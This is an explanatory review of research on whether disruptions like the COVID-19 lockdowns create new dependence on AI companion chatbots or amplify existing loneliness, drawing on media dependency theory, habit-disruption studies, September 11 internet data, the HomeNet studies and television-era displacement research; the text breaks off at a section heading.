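# Crises and dependence on AI companions: what research on home media use and the pandemic shows

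## What would count as new dependence, and what as an amplified habit?

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, comfort or romance. Downloads of Replika, one of the best known, surged in April 2020, while much of the world was in lockdown. The lockdowns may have created new dependence, if people who would never have looked for company in an app tried one, liked it and came to rely on it. Or they may have amplified existing loneliness or habits, if the people who downloaded Replika were already lonely or already spent their evenings in online conversation, and now had more hours to fill and fewer other ways to fill them. Download counts are not enough to tell which happened, because they don't show what users' lives were like in February 2020 or whether they still opened the app in 2021.

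If disruptions create dependence, each new pandemic or war adds to the number of dependent people. If they mostly amplify existing habits, the number to watch before the next crisis is how many people are already lonely.

"AI companion" here covers products that companies sell as companions, such as Replika and Character.AI, and general assistants such as ChatGPT when someone talks to them for company. Companionship use means using any chatbot for social conversation, personal advice or company, rather than for tasks like fixing a spreadsheet. A disruption is an event that breaks daily routines or cuts people off from others. It can be shared (a pandemic, a war, a flood) or personal (a breakup, a bereavement, a lost job).

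Isolation means having few contacts, while loneliness is the feeling of having less connection than one wants. Lockdown isolated many people but did not make all of them lonely, and many people had been lonely the year before while working in full offices.

Displacement is a loss of contact with people because time or need goes to a medium instead. The "Internet paradox" studies of the 1990s raised this worry about the home internet. Someone who chats with Replika while every café is shut probably displaces little contact, but they do displace some if they continue after the cafés reopen and see friends less as a result. Researchers also disagree about who gains more from a social technology. On the "rich get richer" view, it is people with more social support, while on the social compensation view, it is people with less, because the technology fills a gap.

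Persistence is use that stays above its earlier level after the disruption has ended. Dependence is a stronger claim. It means that a person finds the use hard to reduce, and either feels distress when it is unavailable or suffers harm to other parts of life. Frequent use alone does not make someone dependent, just as a man is not dependent on the telephone merely because he phones his sister every night.

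### Users times minutes

Any figure for total use is a product of two numbers:

total use = number of users × average use per user

In an invented town of 1,000 people, 100 chat with an AI companion for 30 minutes a day, for a total of 3,000 minutes. During a lockdown, the total doubles to 6,000. The same 100 people may now be chatting for 60 minutes each, which is intensification, or 200 people may be chatting for 30 minutes each, which is new adoption. It could also be a mixture of the two, such as 150 people chatting for 40 minutes each. If a company reports only its total traffic, readers can't tell which of these happened.

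Some months after the lockdown, the total is 4,200 minutes. This could mean that the original 100 users have gone back to 30 minutes each, for 3,000 minutes, and that 40 of the 100 newcomers stayed and also chat for 30 minutes each, for the other 1,200. The total would be the same if the original users were back at 30 minutes and all 100 newcomers stayed but chat for only 12 minutes each. It would also be the same if every newcomer left and the original users now chat for 42 minutes each, or if 60 original users quit and everyone else chats for 30 minutes. Researchers would have to follow the same individuals over time to tell which of these happened.

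Suppose such data exist and show that 40 newcomers stayed. That would establish lasting adoption in the town but not new dependence, since half an hour a day with a chatbot may matter about as much to someone as half an hour of radio. To establish dependence, a researcher has to find out what happens when these people try to cut down or when the service goes offline for a week, and whether their sleep, work or friendships have suffered. Dependence can also grow without any increase in total minutes, as when an original user still chats for 30 minutes but, since the lockdown, panics whenever the app is down.

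Use may also have been growing anyway. If the town would have reached 4,200 minutes without a lockdown, the lockdown had no lasting effect on the total. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs a group of similar people who escaped the disruption, or at least a projection of the earlier trend.

### Four outcomes and the data that separate them

A disruption can end in any of the four ways below, and some of them can be true together.

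| Outcome | In the invented town | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary surge | The total returns to 3,000 minutes after the lockdown | Use before, during and well after the disruption |
| Amplification | The extra minutes come mostly from the original 100, or from newcomers who were lonely before the lockdown | Each person's habits and loneliness before the disruption, and the change in that person's use |
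| Lasting new adoption | 40 newcomers still chat a year later | The same people's use long after the disruption has ended, against a comparison group or the earlier trend |
| New dependence | Some users cannot cut down, or suffer without the app, and had no such trouble before | Repeated measures of dependence that begin before the disruption, against a comparison group |

Amplification is harder to identify. It means that a disruption raises use most among people who already had the habit or the need behind it, but someone can have the need without the habit. If all 100 newcomers in the town were lonely before the lockdown, a researcher who counts accounts will report new adoption, a researcher who measured loneliness in advance will report amplification, and both will be right. An amplified surge can also be harmful or long-lasting. A person who was already lonely might discover an AI companion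 during a lockdown and become dependent on it for the first time.

Distinguishing new dependence from an amplified habit requires a baseline, but researchers rarely have data on loneliness and chatbot use from just before a crisis. Most crisis studies begin when the crisis does and rely on people's recall of what they were like earlier, which is a poor substitute when fear or boredom distorts memory.

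### Threat and the lack of alternatives

Three older accounts of how disruptions affect behaviour make different predictions about the town. Sandra Ball-Rokeach and Melvin DeFleur proposed media system dependency theory in 1976, when the media meant newspapers, radio and television. Vozab, Mihalec and Uremović explain in *Media Dependency in a Multiple Crisis* (2023) that, under this theory, people depend on the media to the extent that they need its information to reach their goals. These goals are understanding (of the social world or of oneself), orientation (knowing what to do, or how to deal with other people) and play, alone or in company.

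This reliance rises when the surroundings become threatening or ambiguous, because people's usual ways of making sense of events stop working and they turn to the media to ease their discomfort and decide what to do. It also rises when people have fewer other ways to meet the same goal. Lockdown created both conditions. The theory therefore predicts a broad rise in use, steepest among those who feel most threatened and have the fewest alternatives, and then a fall once the threat lifts and the alternatives return, which is the temporary surge in the invented town.

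"Dependency" in this theory is much weaker than dependence as defined above. A sailor depends on the weather forecast in Ball-Rokeach's sense but can stop checking it without missing it. High media dependency in a crisis is therefore not evidence that people have trouble stopping using media.

The research that Vozab and colleagues review found that how threatened people felt did not closely match the danger they were in. People who had stayed in war zones felt less threatened, and depended less on media, than people who had fled to refugee camps. People were also more likely to depend on a medium they already knew, which brings some amplification of habit into a theory that is mostly about circumstances. Perceived threat was more closely linked to reliance on conversation with other people than to reliance on mass media. It is unclear which of these a chatbot more closely resembles, since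 it is a media product that people converse with.

Their own study shows how hard it is to establish a baseline. A magnitude 5.5 earthquake struck Zagreb on 22 March 2020, when Croatia was already under pandemic restrictions. Between 7 and 25 April, Vozab and colleagues surveyed 741 people online about their media use in the previous month. They found three goals behind that use: understanding society, understanding oneself, and a combined goal of play and communication. People who felt vulnerable to misinformation tended to withdraw from media, which the plain version of the theory would not predict. But 78% of the respondents were women and 59% were under 30. All of them answered only once, after both disasters had begun, so the survey can show what they wanted from media during the double crisis but not whether that had changed since January.

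### Broken routines

The habit discontinuity hypothesis treats a habit as a response that has become automatic because a person has repeated it in stable surroundings, which act as its cue. In *Habit Discontinuity, Self-Activation, and the Diminishing Influence of Context Change*, Thomas, Poortinga and Sautkina (2016) describe an experiment in which people in a cinema were given stale popcorn. Those with a strong popcorn habit ate far more of it than those with a weak one, but this difference did not appear in a dark room with no connection to the habit. Without the cue, a habit has less influence on what people do, and for a while they have to think about their actions. Verplanken, Walker and colleagues (2008), in *Context change and travel mode choice*, describe this as a window in which people are more likely to deliberate.

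The best field test concerns house moves. In *Empowering interventions to promote sustainable lifestyles*, Verplanken and Roy (2016) recruited 800 participants, half from households that had recently moved and half from matched households that had not. Some in each half received an intervention promoting sustainable behaviour, and the others received nothing. The participants reported how often they performed 25 environment-related behaviours, at the start and again eight weeks later. The intervention worked better on recent movers, even after the researchers controlled for past behaviour, habit strength, intentions and values. People seemed to be more responsive to it for about three months after moving.

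The experiment tested a disruption combined with a push. For AI companions, the closest equivalent to the push would be an advertisement, a place in the app store rankings or a friend's recommendation. Applied to the town, the hypothesis predicts new adoption, concentrated in the early months and including people with no earlier habit of this kind.

Whether the new behaviour lasts depends on how long habits take to form. Phillippa Lally and colleagues, whose results Thomas and colleagues report, followed people trying to establish simple daily health behaviours. The median time to a stable habit was 66 days, but it ranged from 18 to 254 days, and some participants formed no measurable habit. A lockdown of two or three months is about long enough for a typical person to form a habit.

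Old habits, meanwhile, fade slowly. Walker, Thomas and Verplanken (2015), in *Old habits die hard*, measured the travel habits of staff at the environmental charity WWF UK before their office moved, then one week and four weeks afterwards. The old habit weakened gradually as the new one grew stronger, so for a time people had both.

If habits depend on cues, two predictions follow for AI companions, though none of these studies tested them. First, a lockdown should also disrupt the habits of existing users. Somebody who always chatted with Replika on the train home loses that cue when the commute stops. This effect is the opposite of amplification, and it would be easy to miss in a graph of total downloads. Second, a habit formed in lockdown should last best where its cue remains, as it does for using a phone in bed. People who move house stay in their new surroundings, but people coming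 out of lockdown return to the old office and its cues. A bereavement or a divorce is more like a house move, because the old surroundings do not come back, so personal disruptions ought to lead to more lasting adoption than shared ones.

### Goals that were already there

A broken routine explains why behaviour becomes open to change, but not which way it changes. The self-activation hypothesis addresses the direction by proposing that values that are part of a person's self-image are more likely to guide behaviour when something activates them. Verplanken and colleagues combined the two hypotheses and tested them on how 433 employees of an English university travelled to work. Employees who cared about the environment and had recently moved house drove less than equally concerned employees who had not moved. The move seems to have let their concern influence how they travelled.

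Thomas and colleagues repeated the test on 18,053 people from a survey representative of the United Kingdom. From their statistical model they calculated the probability that a person would commute by car, for people with weak and with strong environmental attitudes and for different lengths of time at the same address:

| Time at the address | Weak attitudes | Strong attitudes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
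| 1 month | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 12 months | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| 10 years | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.05 |

The gap is widest just after the move and shrinks as people settle into routines, though it never quite closes. The effects are small by the usual standards. The data also come from a single point in time, so the apparent effect of time since moving may partly reflect the kind of people who move often, who tend to be younger. The researchers adjusted for age but had no record of how anyone travelled before the move.

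Applied to companionship, self-activation predicts that most new users in the town will be people who already wanted someone to talk to but had not acted on it. This would be an existing need amplified through a new behaviour, though a count of users would show only new adoption. The British figures also suggest that such a change fades for many people within a year or two.

People do not always want the habits they form during a disruption. *Contextual disruptions and behavioral change*, a blog post, summarises a study in which the psychologists McMillan, Milyavskaya and Burns asked people during the COVID-19 pandemic which of their behaviours they wanted to change. About 73% named something new they wanted to start, 63% something they wanted to stop, and 36% a behaviour they wanted to keep from becoming a habit. Wanting to prevent a habit is close to a warning sign of dependence, and it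 would not appear in a usage log.

The three accounts can all be partly right, but they differ in what they predict for certain people. Dependency theory predicts that use will rise in someone who was badly frightened by the virus but already lived alone and worked from home, so that the lockdown hardly changed their daily routine. Habit discontinuity gives no reason to expect that rise. The predictions are reversed for someone who felt no fear but lost the commute, the office and the gym in one week. If use rose in both kinds of people only when they had been lonely before the lockdown, that would favor self-activation.

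### September 11 as an early test

The attacks of September 11, 2001 were the first major shock to the United States after the internet had reached a large share of homes. Researchers were already tracking internet use, and their figures separate the number of users from the time each spent online. Pew Research Center's *The Commons of the Tragedy* (2001) cites data from the traffic firm comScore, which counted 130 million people online worldwide on the day of the attacks, 18% fewer than the 159 million of the previous Tuesday. Among those who went online for information, minutes online more than doubled. If that held for everyone online, total time rose by about 60% even though there were fewer users (0.82 × 2 is about 1.64). The true rise was probably smaller. *How Americans Used the Internet After the Terror Attack* (Rainie, 2001) reports a telephone survey from the two days after the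 attacks, which found that people online were spending only a bit more time there than usual.

Use intensified while the number of people online fell. Who went online more or less depended a good deal on experience. According to Pew Research Center, veteran users went online much more intensively than newcomers, and those who had first gone online within the past year were the likeliest to cut back. This pattern is a fairly clear example of an amplified habit.

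Most people turned to television rather than the internet, the newest medium. Rainie found that 81% of Americans got most of their information about the attacks from television, and internet users relied on it as heavily as everyone else. Online conversation did grow. In the first two days, 13% of internet users read or posted comments about the attacks, compared with the 4% who visit chat rooms on a typical day. This comparison overstates the increase, because the 13% covers two days and includes bulletin boards and email lists. On the day of the attacks alone, the figure was 8%.

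The change in media use after the attacks was brief. On a typical day between September 12 and 19, 51% of American internet users went online, down from 56% in late summer. By the last third of the month, Pew Research Center put the figure at 57%. Glade (2004), in *September 11, 2001*, analysed the media journals that a group of university students kept that week. The students described a tremendous dependence on the news during the attacks, but the time they spent on it had dropped sharply by the end of the week. They said they were weary of the images, the reports no longer contained anything new, and they had coursework to do. Dependency theory predicts a fall when the threat recedes. The students' news use fell while the country was still preparing for war, which suggests that boredom and obligations can end a surge sooner than that.

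*One year later* (2002), a Pew Internet & American Life Project report based on a survey of 2,501 adults in the summer of 2002, found that only 2% of internet users said the September 11 attacks had had a major effect on how much time they spent online. They divided evenly between more and less. Between the attacks and the survey, about 8 million Americans went online for the first time. The internet was growing anyway, so anyone who compared only the number of users before and after might have wrongly attributed the increase to the attacks.

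Contact between people did last, though. In the weeks after the attacks, 17% of email users wrote to somebody they had not been in touch with for years, and 83% of those were still in touch the following summer. Daily internet users were more likely than lighter users to have written to a lost contact, as were the 11% of Americans who said their lives were still far from normal. Among the internet users in that 11%, 30% had done so, compared with 14% of those whose lives had returned to normal. This group was also more likely to be online on a typical day (60% compared with 53%), but it can have included only about 140 respondents, so the seven-point gap could be chance. Their heavier use also would not count as persistence in the sense used here, because the disruption had not ended for them.

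The September 11 attacks frightened people across the country, but most could still go to work or school and see friends, so the evidence bears much more on threat than on disrupted routines. Lockdown did disrupt routines. In *Media Use in Digital Everyday Life*, which draws on qualitative studies, the Norwegian media researcher Ytre-Arne (2023) finds that early lockdown destabilised people's media repertoires, meaning all the media a person uses and how they fit together. Media use became more digital and less mobile, and it stayed social, though people also tired of living through screens. Ytre-Arne finds a related pattern in personal transitions such as the birth of a child, when settled ways of using media are disrupted and digital media play a larger role as people reorient themselves.

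Thinking in repertoires changes what the invented town should measure. One of its 100 newcomers may have spent the half hour before sleep in an online forum for years, then switched to an AI companion during lockdown. The companion's figures show a new user and 30 new minutes, but the person's habit of looking for company on a screen at night isn't new. Their human contact hasn't changed either, unless people in the forum used to reply to them.

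## Did bringing the internet into the home reduce contact with other people?

Home internet connections spread through the United States in the late 1990s without a lockdown or attack to drive them. Those years therefore help show whether people who take up a new way of talking to others in ordinary times then talk less to the people around them. The best-known study of this question was HomeNet, a field trial run from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Its main report, *Internet paradox* (1998), by the social psychologist Robert Kraut and colleagues, found that heavier users lost contact with people and became lonelier. A few years later, the same group found that most of the harm had faded.

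### The Pittsburgh families

In 1995 and 1996 the HomeNet team gave computers and internet connections to 93 families. The team recruited the families through four high school journalism programmes and four community development organisations (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001, *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*), and the group was more mixed than internet users in general at the time. Software on a server logged each person's hours online, email volume and website visits. Participants completed a survey before they went online and another in May 1997. The 1998 report analyses 169 people in 73 households over their first one to two years online.

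The surveys asked people how many minutes a day they spent with each member of their household and how many people were in their social circle, nearby and far away. Standard questionnaires measured loneliness, symptoms of depression and the stress of daily life.

Because every family received a connection, the study avoided one common problem, which is that people who choose to go online may differ from people who don't. Participants still chose how much to use it, so the researchers compared heavier users with lighter ones and adjusted for how each person had started out. In simplified form, their model for loneliness was:

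loneliness in 1997 = a × loneliness at the start + b × internet use + other characteristics + error

The coefficient b was above zero, so of two people who were equally lonely at the start, the one who used the internet more tended to end up lonelier. The results for depression and stress pointed the same way. Heavier users also talked less with their families, and their social circles shrank.

The changes were small. *Researchers Find Sad, Lonely World in Cyberspace*, a *New York Times* report that the health site HealthyPlace reprints, gives them for each weekly hour online:

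| Measure | Scale or average | Change per weekly hour online |
|---|---|---|
| Social circle | 66 people on average | 2.7 fewer people |
| Depression | 0 to 3 | 0.03 higher |
| Loneliness | 1 to 5 | 0.02 higher |

On these figures, someone online for five hours a week would have ended the study with about 11 fewer people in their social circle than a similar person online for one hour, but their loneliness score would have been only 0.08 higher.

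Sara Kiesler, who led the study with Kraut, said on a Markle Foundation question-and-answer page that the team saw no threshold of use at which the losses began. The losses grew steadily with use. The finding therefore concerned ordinary families, and it provides little evidence about dependence, which the study did not measure.

The researchers called the result a paradox because the participants used the internet mostly to communicate, and communication is usually good for people. Kraut described teenagers who hurried home from school to exchange email with friends they had seen an hour before. Kraut, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (1999), in *Information and Communication*, studied 229 people in 110 households during their first year online and found that email drove their internet use more than the web did.

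Kraut suspected that the problem was what people gave up to be online. Email and chat rooms are convenient because people don't have to be in the same place at the same time, and they can drop an acquaintance without running into them again. Friends who live nearby are more trouble, but they can babysit at short notice. Kraut worried that "the easy is driving out the good". This is displacement, and one participant, Rabbi Alvin Berkun, more or less described it to the *Times*. Berkun said that the internet had been a way of being connected, through newspapers and other rabbis around the country, but also mentioned a wife who sometimes resented it, and conceded, "I guess I am away from where my family is".

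The team also checked whether the causation ran the other way. People who were lonelier or more depressed at the start did not go on to use the internet more, as the loneliest should have if loneliness were the main driver of use. This is evidence against amplification, at least when researchers give everyone a free computer.

### How far to trust the first result

The study made front-page news and was criticized almost immediately. Newspaper columnist Bob Brand relayed two of the main objections in *Net Depression?* (1998). Donna Hoffman, a Vanderbilt University researcher, had asked where the control group was and what evidence there was that the sample was random. There was no such evidence, because the team had recruited through schools and community groups. Zinberg wrote in *Bad News From Cyberspace?* that there had been a control group, but the researchers dropped it early on after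 its members got bored.

Even without a control group, comparing heavy users with light ones can show whether the amount of use makes a difference. Kraut argued that this was the best way to see what people give up, because they can report what they did online but not what they would have done instead. But the comparison can't show whether the 93 families as a whole ended up with less contact than their neighbours who had no internet connection.

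A third variable could also have produced the result. Some of the teenagers finished high school during the study and left for college, which would have changed their social circles. This would look like an effect of the internet only if those teenagers were also unusually heavy users for their age, but nobody can rule that out. Similarly, an unhappy marriage might make a person both lonelier and more likely to use the computer.

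Only 169 of the 256 people who filled in the first survey also filled in the second. If satisfied heavy users were less likely to fill in the second, the harm would look worse than it was.

The participants also started out with unusually high well-being, busy social lives and strong ties. This limits who the result applies to, though it cannot by itself explain why heavy users did worse than light users, since the model adjusted for starting levels. People with many close relationships have more to lose when they spend an evening online, and Kiesler and colleagues accept that a more isolated group might have gained. Few of the participants' friends and relatives had internet access in 1995, so anyone who spent an hour on email had to spend much of it writing to people they hardly knew.

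Despite these limitations, the study is useful because it recorded actual use, when most research relied on people's estimates, and followed the same individuals over time. Its sponsors included Intel, Hewlett Packard and Apple, and the researchers had expected to find benefits. A small real effect among these families, in those years, seems most likely.

### The same people, nine months later

The team had sent out a third survey in February 1998, six months before the newspapers reported the first results. *Internet Paradox Revisited*, which appeared in 2002, uses it to follow 208 of the original participants, everyone who had completed at least two of the three surveys. By then about half had been online for nearly three years and the rest for about two. Kiesler and colleagues set the old and new results side by side:

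| Measure | Heavier users in the 1998 report | Heavier users over the longer period |
|---|---|---|
| Local social circle | Shrank | No overall effect |
| Distant social circle | Shrank | No overall effect |
| Family communication | Fell | No overall effect |
| Loneliness | Rose | Rose at first, then no effect |
| Depressive symptoms | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Stress | Rose | Rose |

The early rise in loneliness and depression also appears in the larger group, so the follow-up does not suggest that the first result was a fluke. But between May 1997 and February 1998, heavier use was associated with a fall in depressive symptoms and was no longer associated with changes in loneliness.

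Stress was the exception. The team guessed that people had more messages to wade through, or that complicated tasks such as downloading music frustrated them, according to *New Study Finds Internet Use To Be Less Depressing, But Stressful* (Carnegie Mellon News, 2001). Kraut also suggested that the internet had become one more item on people's to-do lists. A separate group, LaRose and colleagues, had attributed some of the depression in the first study to similar irritations, such as failed connections. If they were right, part of the early harm came from clumsy technology and had little to do with lost friendships.

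### Who gained and who lost

*Internet Paradox Revisited* also reports a new study of 406 people in the Pittsburgh area who had recently bought a computer or a television. The researchers surveyed them three times between February 1998 and February 1999. They planned an experiment, offering free internet service to a random half of the computer buyers and giving the others $225. Within six months, however, 84% of the households that got the money had arranged their own internet access, compared with 94% of those with the free service. Because the groups now differed so little, the researchers merged them and went back to comparing heavier users with lighter ones. The television buyers added people with little or no internet use to this comparison, since only 28% of them were online after six months.

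On average, the results were nearly the opposite of those in 1998. Heavier users reported larger growth in both their local and distant social circles, more face-to-face time with friends and family, and more trust in people. Watching television was the only home activity that declined overall as people got online, and nearly all of that decline was among adults. In these households, time online seems to have replaced television more than conversation.

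Some of the changes were negative. Stress again rose slightly with use. Heavier users also came to know less about Pittsburgh and were less keen to stay there, perhaps because their attention had shifted to people and places further away.

The measure of internet use was weaker this time because the team relied on participants' own reports. Where the team could check those reports against automatic records, the two agreed only moderately, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.42. The chapter by Kiesler and colleagues also gives 446 participants, while the published article gives 406, so the chapter's coefficients, including the one below, may differ slightly from the final ones.

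The effects differed between people in ways the averages didn't show. The researchers had set out to test two competing hypotheses. The rich-get-richer hypothesis is that sociable people gain more, because they have the skills to make friends online and many existing relationships to keep up there. The social compensation hypothesis is that shy people gain more, because the internet offers them company and advice they can't find locally. On this second view, people with good relationships might even lose by swapping close friends for online acquaintances. Kiesler and colleagues cite a precedent from medicine, where peer support groups could harm cancer patients whose spouses already supported them well.

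To choose between the hypotheses, the researchers added an interaction to their model. This lets the effect of internet use depend on what a person is like:

effect of internet use on loneliness = b + c × extraversion

Here b is the effect for someone of average extraversion, and c is how much the effect changes for each one-point rise in extraversion. The chapter gives c as −0.08. Suppose b is zero and an average person scores 0 on extraversion, a typical extravert 1 and a typical introvert −1. Each extra unit of internet use then lowers the extravert's loneliness by 0.08 and raises the introvert's by the same amount. If half the participants are extraverts and half introverts, the average effect is zero, and a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that internet use does not affect loneliness.

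Extraverts who used the internet more also did better on self-esteem, negative moods, time pressure and community involvement, while introverts who used it more did worse. The evidence on social support is thinner, because only two interactions were significant. People who began with more support gained more in family communication and computer skills. The gain in computer skills may simply mean that they had more relatives to ask for help.

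So the results favoured the rich-get-richer hypothesis. There was also a hint that people with less support tried to compensate, as they were somewhat more likely than others to use the internet to meet new people, visit chat rooms and entertain themselves, although the correlations were weak (−0.11 and −0.14). People who look for company online may not find it, so a study of who uses a technology cannot settle who benefits. In *Do the Socially Rich Get Richer?*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues later combined 178 samples from research on social network sites and found that socially anxious adults used the sites more but did not obtain more support or other social resources from them.

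Other evidence favours compensation. *Social support and digital inequality* (Rains and Tsetsi, 2016) analysed a telephone survey of 2,255 American adults from late 2010. Among people who were not online, the support they felt they could call on varied with age, race and the size of their social network. These gaps were smaller or absent among internet users, or among those who also used a social network site. But this was a single survey, and disadvantaged people who get online may already differ from those who don't. The rich-get-richer result is stronger evidence on this point because that study followed people over time, though only in one city in one year.

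### HomeNetToo

The first HomeNet families were well connected socially, and the people in the second study could afford a new computer or television. In a similar trial, HomeNetToo, Linda Jackson and colleagues at Michigan State University gave computers, internet service and technical support to 90 low-income families in a midwestern city, starting in December 2000. The 117 adults who took part were mostly African American women, and about half had a family income below $15,000 a year. Most had little or no experience of the internet. As in the first HomeNet study, a server logged what they did online.

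Jackson, von Eye and Biocca report in *The Social Impact of Internet Use* that internet use had no effect on any of ten measures of social involvement or six measures of well-being. Extraversion and the number of daily hassles predicted how depressed a person was, but time online did not. According to *The Impact of Internet use on the Other Side of the Digital Divide*, participants spent as much time with friends after getting the internet as before, and somewhat more time with their families. They were online for an average of 43 minutes a day.

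That average is misleading, though. Jackson, Barbatsis and colleagues report a median of only about 12 minutes a day for the first six months in *Home Internet Use In Low-Income Families*. A few heavy users pulled up the mean, and by the end of the trial 22% of the participants had stopped using the internet. With 117 people, many of whom barely used the internet, the study could have detected a large effect but might easily have missed one as small as HomeNet's.

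The researchers attribute the lack of an effect to people using the internet for information rather than for socializing. People sent about three emails a week on average, and about half never used email. Most of their friends and relatives had no internet access, so they had hardly anyone to write to. Some also thought chat rooms were dangerous because of predators.

The explanation is sensible, but a low volume of email is not enough to explain why one group lost contact with other people and the other did not. In their summary of the original HomeNet trial, Jackson and colleagues report that its first 48 families were online for about an hour a week and sent roughly half an email per person. If those figures are comparable, the Pittsburgh participants emailed even less than the HomeNetToo participants, yet their contact with other people declined with internet use. Email may, however,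 have taken up a larger share of their time online.

### Why did the harm fade?

The researchers considered three explanations for the improvement among the original families: the users may have matured, the internet itself may have improved, or more of the users' friends and relatives may have come online. They could not separate these explanations in the follow-up because all three changes would have affected the same people at the same time.

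Maturing is unlikely to explain most of the recovery, though it may have helped individuals such as Rebecca Berkun, the rabbi's 17-year-old daughter. She told the *Times* that she spent an hour or more a day online at first, much of it in teenage chat rooms, until the same kind of people saying the same kind of things "got kind of old". If maturing explained the recovery, newcomers in any year should go through a bad period before they learn from experience. The computer buyers of 1998 showed no sign of one on average, though fewer of them were complete beginners. Nearly all the HomeNetToo participants were complete beginners, and they had no bad first year either.

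Kiesler and colleagues favour the explanation that the internet and its surroundings changed, because the original families began to do better while the new sample was also doing well. Between 1995 and 1998, the number of Americans with internet access at home more than quadrupled. Instant messaging arrived, as did far more local news, shopping and health information. But this explanation covers two different changes. Better services should help everyone who uses them, whereas having more friends and relatives online helps only people who spend their time online talking to them.

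A later study helps to separate the two explanations. *Internet Use and Psychological Well-Being*, a review in which Kraut and Moira Burke look back on 15 years of research, describes a national survey that began in late 2000 and followed 922 Americans for a year. By then, services had improved greatly and many more people were online. Heavier use was still associated with a rise in depression over the year, much as it had been in the first HomeNet report, which would be unexpected if the internet had simply become a better place.

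The researchers then separated internet use by purpose. People who talked more with friends and family online became less depressed. People who used the internet more to meet new people, or to spend time in groups made up mostly of strangers, became more depressed. Looking for information, shopping and entertainment made no significant difference. The third explanation therefore fits best. In 1995 most of the participants' close friends and relatives could not be reached online, so being online took time away from them. Once those friends and relatives had email, participants could use their time online to keep in touch with them.

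This survey also complicates the rich-get-richer result. Among people who talked to strangers online, depression rose most in those who started with the most friends and support, as one would expect if strangers were taking time from better company. People with rich social lives seem to benefit from the internet when they use it to see more of their friends, and to do worse when it replaces time with those friends.

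The evidence for this account is good but not conclusive. In the study of computer and television buyers, taking account of what people used the internet for did not significantly change the results. *In Defense of the Internet* (Shaw and Gant, 2002) also found that talking to a stranger could go with better moods. Over four to eight weeks, 40 students held five online chats with an anonymous partner about questions such as which car they would buy or whether they read their horoscope. The students became less lonely and less depressed, and felt they had more support. But all of them chatted, so the study cannot show how their moods would have changed without the chats. A few scheduled chats also take much less time than an hour in a chat room every evening.

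There is less evidence on whether the internet displaces other contact than on how it affects mood, and the findings can reverse depending on the method. In a study by Kraut and colleagues with the Pew Internet & American Life Project, people who communicated online with a particular person also phoned and met that person more, which suggests that the internet adds to friendship. But when the researchers followed the same people over time, greater internet use was associated with a decline in visits to that person. Close friends both email and visit each other, so a single survey finds the two together even if email is slowly replacing visits. Kraut and Burke therefore advise readers to distrust conclusions from one-time surveys.

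### From ordinary adoption to a crisis

All of these people took up the internet in ordinary times, or because a researcher gave it to them. Even so, the timing of the HomeNet results is a reason for caution in research on crises. A study that followed new users of an AI companion from April 2020 until the summer of 2021 would cover about as long a period as the first HomeNet report. A finding that heavy users had grown lonelier would be useful, but it would not show that they were still growing lonelier in 2022.

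After a lockdown, the loss of contact might also come later. The Pittsburgh families seem to have given up contact that was available to them when they spent time online, and they lost the most at the beginning. A chatbot habit that began in lockdown would reduce contact most after the reopening, and a study that ended with the restrictions would miss this.

A crisis also weakens the method that HomeNet relied on. Adjusting for participants' initial loneliness does not account for events during the study that change both their loneliness and their internet use. Kraut and Burke give moving house, losing a job and falling seriously ill as examples. In an ordinary year these events happen to a minority of participants, but in a pandemic nearly everyone experiences something similar. A person who has just lost a job may become lonelier and spend more time online without either causing the other.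 Comparison groups are also hard to keep. HomeNet's second study lost its control group within six months because the internet was appealing enough in ordinary times for people to get connected, and in a lockdown they would have had even more reason to do so.

Because the results differed between extraverts and introverts, a crisis study also needs baseline measures of personality and friendships. If chatting with AI companions during lockdown comforted people who had friends to return to but led others to withdraw further from people, the average across users could show no change even though some had become dependent.

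Finally, the Pittsburgh families probably recovered largely because other people joined them online. An AI companion may not connect its user to other people, so it is unclear whether the same recovery could happen.

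## Does time on social media and phones come out of time with people?

People use social media mainly to keep up with friends, so if the Pittsburgh families recovered because the people they knew came online, social media should do little harm to people's contact with each other. But users spend much of their time there scrolling without talking to anyone, and that time has to come from other activities.

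### A fixed day and a similar need

A day has 24 hours, so a person who does more of one thing must do less of something else:

change in time on social media + change in time on everything else = 0

Somebody who starts to spend 72 minutes a day on Instagram has 72 fewer minutes for everything else, if they do only one thing at a time. Those minutes could come from dinner with friends or from the ironing. But people also use their phones while they are with others. *Are Smartphones Enhancing or Displacing Face-to-Face Communication With Close Ties?* (Stevic, Schmuck and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which 85% of mobile phone owners had used their phone during a social activity with family or friends. A husband who scrolls through dinner spends as many minutes with his wife as before, though she may feel that they have less time together.

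The principle of functional similarity predicts that people will give up activities that serve the same need as a new medium, but less well. For example, someone who goes to the cinema purely for entertainment will go less often after buying a television, but will play just as much football.

### What English children gave up for television

The principle comes from a study of English schoolchildren in the mid-1950s, when less than half the population regularly watched television. Himmelweit, Oppenheim and Vince (1958), in *Television and the Child*, compared 1,854 children in London, Portsmouth, Sunderland and Bristol. They paired each child who had a television at home with a child of the same sex, age, intelligence and social class who did not. They also collected a baseline in Norwich by questioning about 2,200 children when hardly any family there had a television. A year later, with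 a new transmitter in operation, they compared the children whose families had bought a television with similar children whose families had not.

The Norwich baseline showed that children whose families later bought a television were already going to Sunday school less regularly than other children. Without it, it would have been easy to mistakenly blame television for the same difference in the other four cities, where children with a set went less regularly than children without one.

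Children with a television watched it for just under two hours a day and almost stopped listening to the radio. Children of 10 and 11 also went to the cinema less often once they had television, and this was still true years later. Those of 13 and 14 cut back only slightly, and within a year they were going as often as teenagers without a television. For the younger children, a film was entertainment, which television provided for free. Teenagers also went to the cinema to meet their friends away from home, which they could not do by watching television at home. Whether two activities are similar therefore depends on what a person wants from them.

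Television did not reduce visits to other children, and families with a set had guests at home more often. But children spent somewhat less time in casual, unplanned company, even though television could not hold a conversation with them. Himmelweit and colleagues explain this decline by arguing that people most readily give up "marginal" activities, which have little structure or purpose.

The study also contains an early case of amplification. The first families to buy a television had the strongest appetite for ready-made entertainment, and their children had already been unusually keen on comics and radio. The researchers called the 30% of children who watched the most "addicts", a label based on viewing time rather than dependence. Many of these children were insecure and ill at ease with others. Children without a set who went to the cinema very often were insecure too, which suggests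 that the need came first and the children turned to whatever was available. Himmelweit and colleagues still thought that heavy viewing made matters worse. Making friends took these children a lot of effort with little promise of success, while television reliably offered "undemanding companionship".

### Two years of contact and five days of it

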